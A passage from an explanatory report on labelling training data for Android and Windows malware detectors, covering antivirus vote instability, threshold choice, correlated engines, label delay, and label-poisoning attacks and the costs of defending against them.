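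The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. In 68% of cases the change was part of a brief glitch, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but 15% occurred with the same version and update date, and the researchers could not explain them. A vote hides much of this instability, if the threshold is sensible:

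| Flags required (t) | Files whose voted label changed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With any threshold from 2 to 31 engines, fewer than 10% of the files changed label. With a threshold of one, a glitch in a single engine can change the label of an otherwise clean file. A threshold of 40 is similarly unstable for files that about 40 engines flag.

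A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also made 356 files whose true class they knew, including new versions of ransomware disguised with obfuscation tools, which make a program's code hard to read and which honest companies also use. When the harmless files were ordinary programs, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well. When the harmless files were also obfuscated, only thresholds of about 45 to 55 kept precision above 95% while catching half of the malware.

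Raising the threshold also shrinks the training data. In LAMDA, going from four flags to ten removes 58% of the malicious apps. The remaining labels are more certain, but the lost apps probably include many that are new or well disguised, which a detector most needs to learn. *MH-1M* (2025), another large Android collection, also recommends a threshold of four. The best threshold may change over time, though, since *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds fluctuated within four months, especially for recent malicious apps.

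Counting 65 engines as 65 independent votes overstates the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found six engines, among them BitDefender, GData and ESET-NOD32, whose verdicts followed almost identical patterns over time on 98% of the files. If these six wrongly flag the same file, their votes alone exceed a threshold of four. In all, 16 engines fell into five such groups, so counting each group once would reduce the 65 votes to 54.

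Some of the similarity has a simple cause, such as two products coming from one company. Other engines tended to change a verdict within a week of another engine doing so, which looks like copying, but Zhu and colleagues caution that the engines may be reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. The researchers also checked 2,071 Android apps over 46 days, and five of the six engines again formed a group. However, several engines that had followed others on Windows files led them on Android apps, so a weighting that works for one kind of file may not suit the other.

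### Labelling now or waiting

Waiting for better verdicts helps with new malware. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites earlier research in which antivirus companies changed their verdicts to correct errors, especially malware they had missed. The engines in the Zhu study caught more of the disguised ransomware after about 100 days than on the first day. But no waiting period guarantees that every verdict is final. After 50 days, only 9% of the files had verdicts from all 65 engines that stayed the same until the end of the study. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan old files automatically, according to *Maat*, so a team that waits has to request a new scan.

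A short wait for labels does little harm, and scanning a file on three consecutive days reveals most of the glitches. With a threshold of one, this cuts the share of files with changing labels from 41.6% to 14.3%. Waiting much longer is harmful because the detector keeps ageing.

Suppose a new family produces 400 apps a month and the detector misses all of them until it has trained on some. The vote identifies half of the family's apps as malicious immediately and 90% after two months. If a team labels 20 of the apps now, ten labels will be correct and ten will wrongly mark malware as harmless. Waiting two months would raise the number of correct labels to 18, but 800 more malicious apps would reach users in the meantime.

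Since later corrections mostly turn "harmless" into "malicious", the team could avoid some of this loss by training on the malicious verdicts now and holding back the harmless ones for a second scan. In the example, it would train on ten correct labels and no wrong ones. However, the training data would then have too few recent harmless apps, which could cause more false alarms when honest developers adopt new features.

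The experiments above provide little evidence about this trade-off, because their simulated analysts gave final labels without delay. A more realistic test would give the detector only the verdicts that existed in each month and correct them later, as a company would have to.

### Attacks on the labels

Attackers can also cause wrong labels on purpose, for example by using many accounts to report a malicious app as safe or to complain about a competitor's harmless one. If those reports become training labels, the detector learns to make the errors the attacker wants.

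An attacker can also corrupt labels based on antivirus votes by altering a harmless app until several engines flag it. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) examines such label spoofing against Android malware detectors. Zhu and colleagues did something similar on the live VirusTotal service to test its accuracy. They obfuscated two harmless programs, a sorting routine and a text editor, and uploaded 80 versions. About three quarters of the engines wrongly flagged at least some of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. A quarter of 65 engines is about 16, so a threshold of four detections would probably have labelled most of the files malicious. A detector trained on many such labels could learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware and block legitimate payment apps that use it for protection.

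An attack can succeed even if every label is correct. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design apps to score high on uncertainty so that analysts receive them. The analysts would label them correctly, but the apps could gradually shift the detector's decision boundary until other malware gets through. They call defending against this an open problem for all published methods of this kind.

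A simpler attack wastes the analysts' time. If someone uploads 500 strange but harmless apps and all of them rank above the real new malware, they could use up a budget of 50 labels ten times over. Choosing some of the apps at random limits the damage, because among 300,000 other apps those 500 would make up less than 0.2% of the random picks on average. However, most random picks teach the detector little.

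How many false labels an attacker needs depends on which samples are mislabelled. In a controlled experiment, *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) tests eight detectors after switching the labels of 10% and 20% of the training data. An attacker would rarely control that much of the data, but Haque, Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that even a low rate of wrong labels can substantially reduce accuracy when the errors depend on an app's features. Apps with few distinctive features lie near the decision boundary, where mislabelling is most likely.

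Suppose analysts label 200 apps in a month, ten of them from a new malware family, and an attacker gets six of those ten labeled harmless. Those six are 3% of the month's labels and 0.02% of a training set of 30,000 apps. They could still cause the detector to classify the family as harmless, because they outnumber the four correct labels for it.

The retraining method can make this worse. Chen and colleagues continue training from the previous month's weights because they found it works better than training from scratch. The newest samples then have the largest losses and change the weights most, which helps the detector adapt to new malware but gives new false labels the same extra influence.

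### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to accept labels only from vetted sources. *AndroTruth* (2025), for instance, is a collection of Android malware based on technical experts' reports. This approach limits coverage and delays labels, because someone has to analyse the malware before reporting on it. Reputable sources can also be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues examined nine antivirus engines that other researchers had chosen as trustworthy. Several wrongly flagged many obfuscated harmless files, and requiring all nine to agree missed half of the malware.

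A team can also limit how much any one source counts, for instance by giving each group of similar engines a single vote and capping the reports it accepts from one account. An attacker who fools one engine in a group of six then gains one vote instead of six. But this also weakens correct warnings. If only those six engines recognise a new piece of malware, its count falls from six to one, below a threshold of four. The team would have to lower the threshold, which makes false labels easier to produce.

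A trusted test set can stop a poisoned version before release, if experts verified its labels by hand and none came from the ordinary label sources. With 200 malicious apps and a true miss rate of 9%, chance moves the measured rate by about four percentage points either way, so a small loss of accuracy would go unnoticed. Labelling those apps takes an analyst two and a half days, and somebody has to add new ones regularly. A test set from May 2014 with no Mecor samples would not have shown whether the June detector could recognise Mecor. An attack that stops the detector from recognising one new family could go undetected for the same reason, though the test would still reveal an attack that damaged the detector more broadly.

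To recover from a poisoned version that gets through, the team needs to have stored earlier versions, with a record of which labels went into each and where those labels came from. Unlike DIRA, which restarts from its original network, a detector that continues from last month's weights inherits any poisoning in them, so the team has to return to the last version before the attack and retrain forward on the labels it still trusts. Until the retraining is finished, users depend on an older detector that misses more of the recent malware, and an attacker who knows this may have new malicious apps ready.
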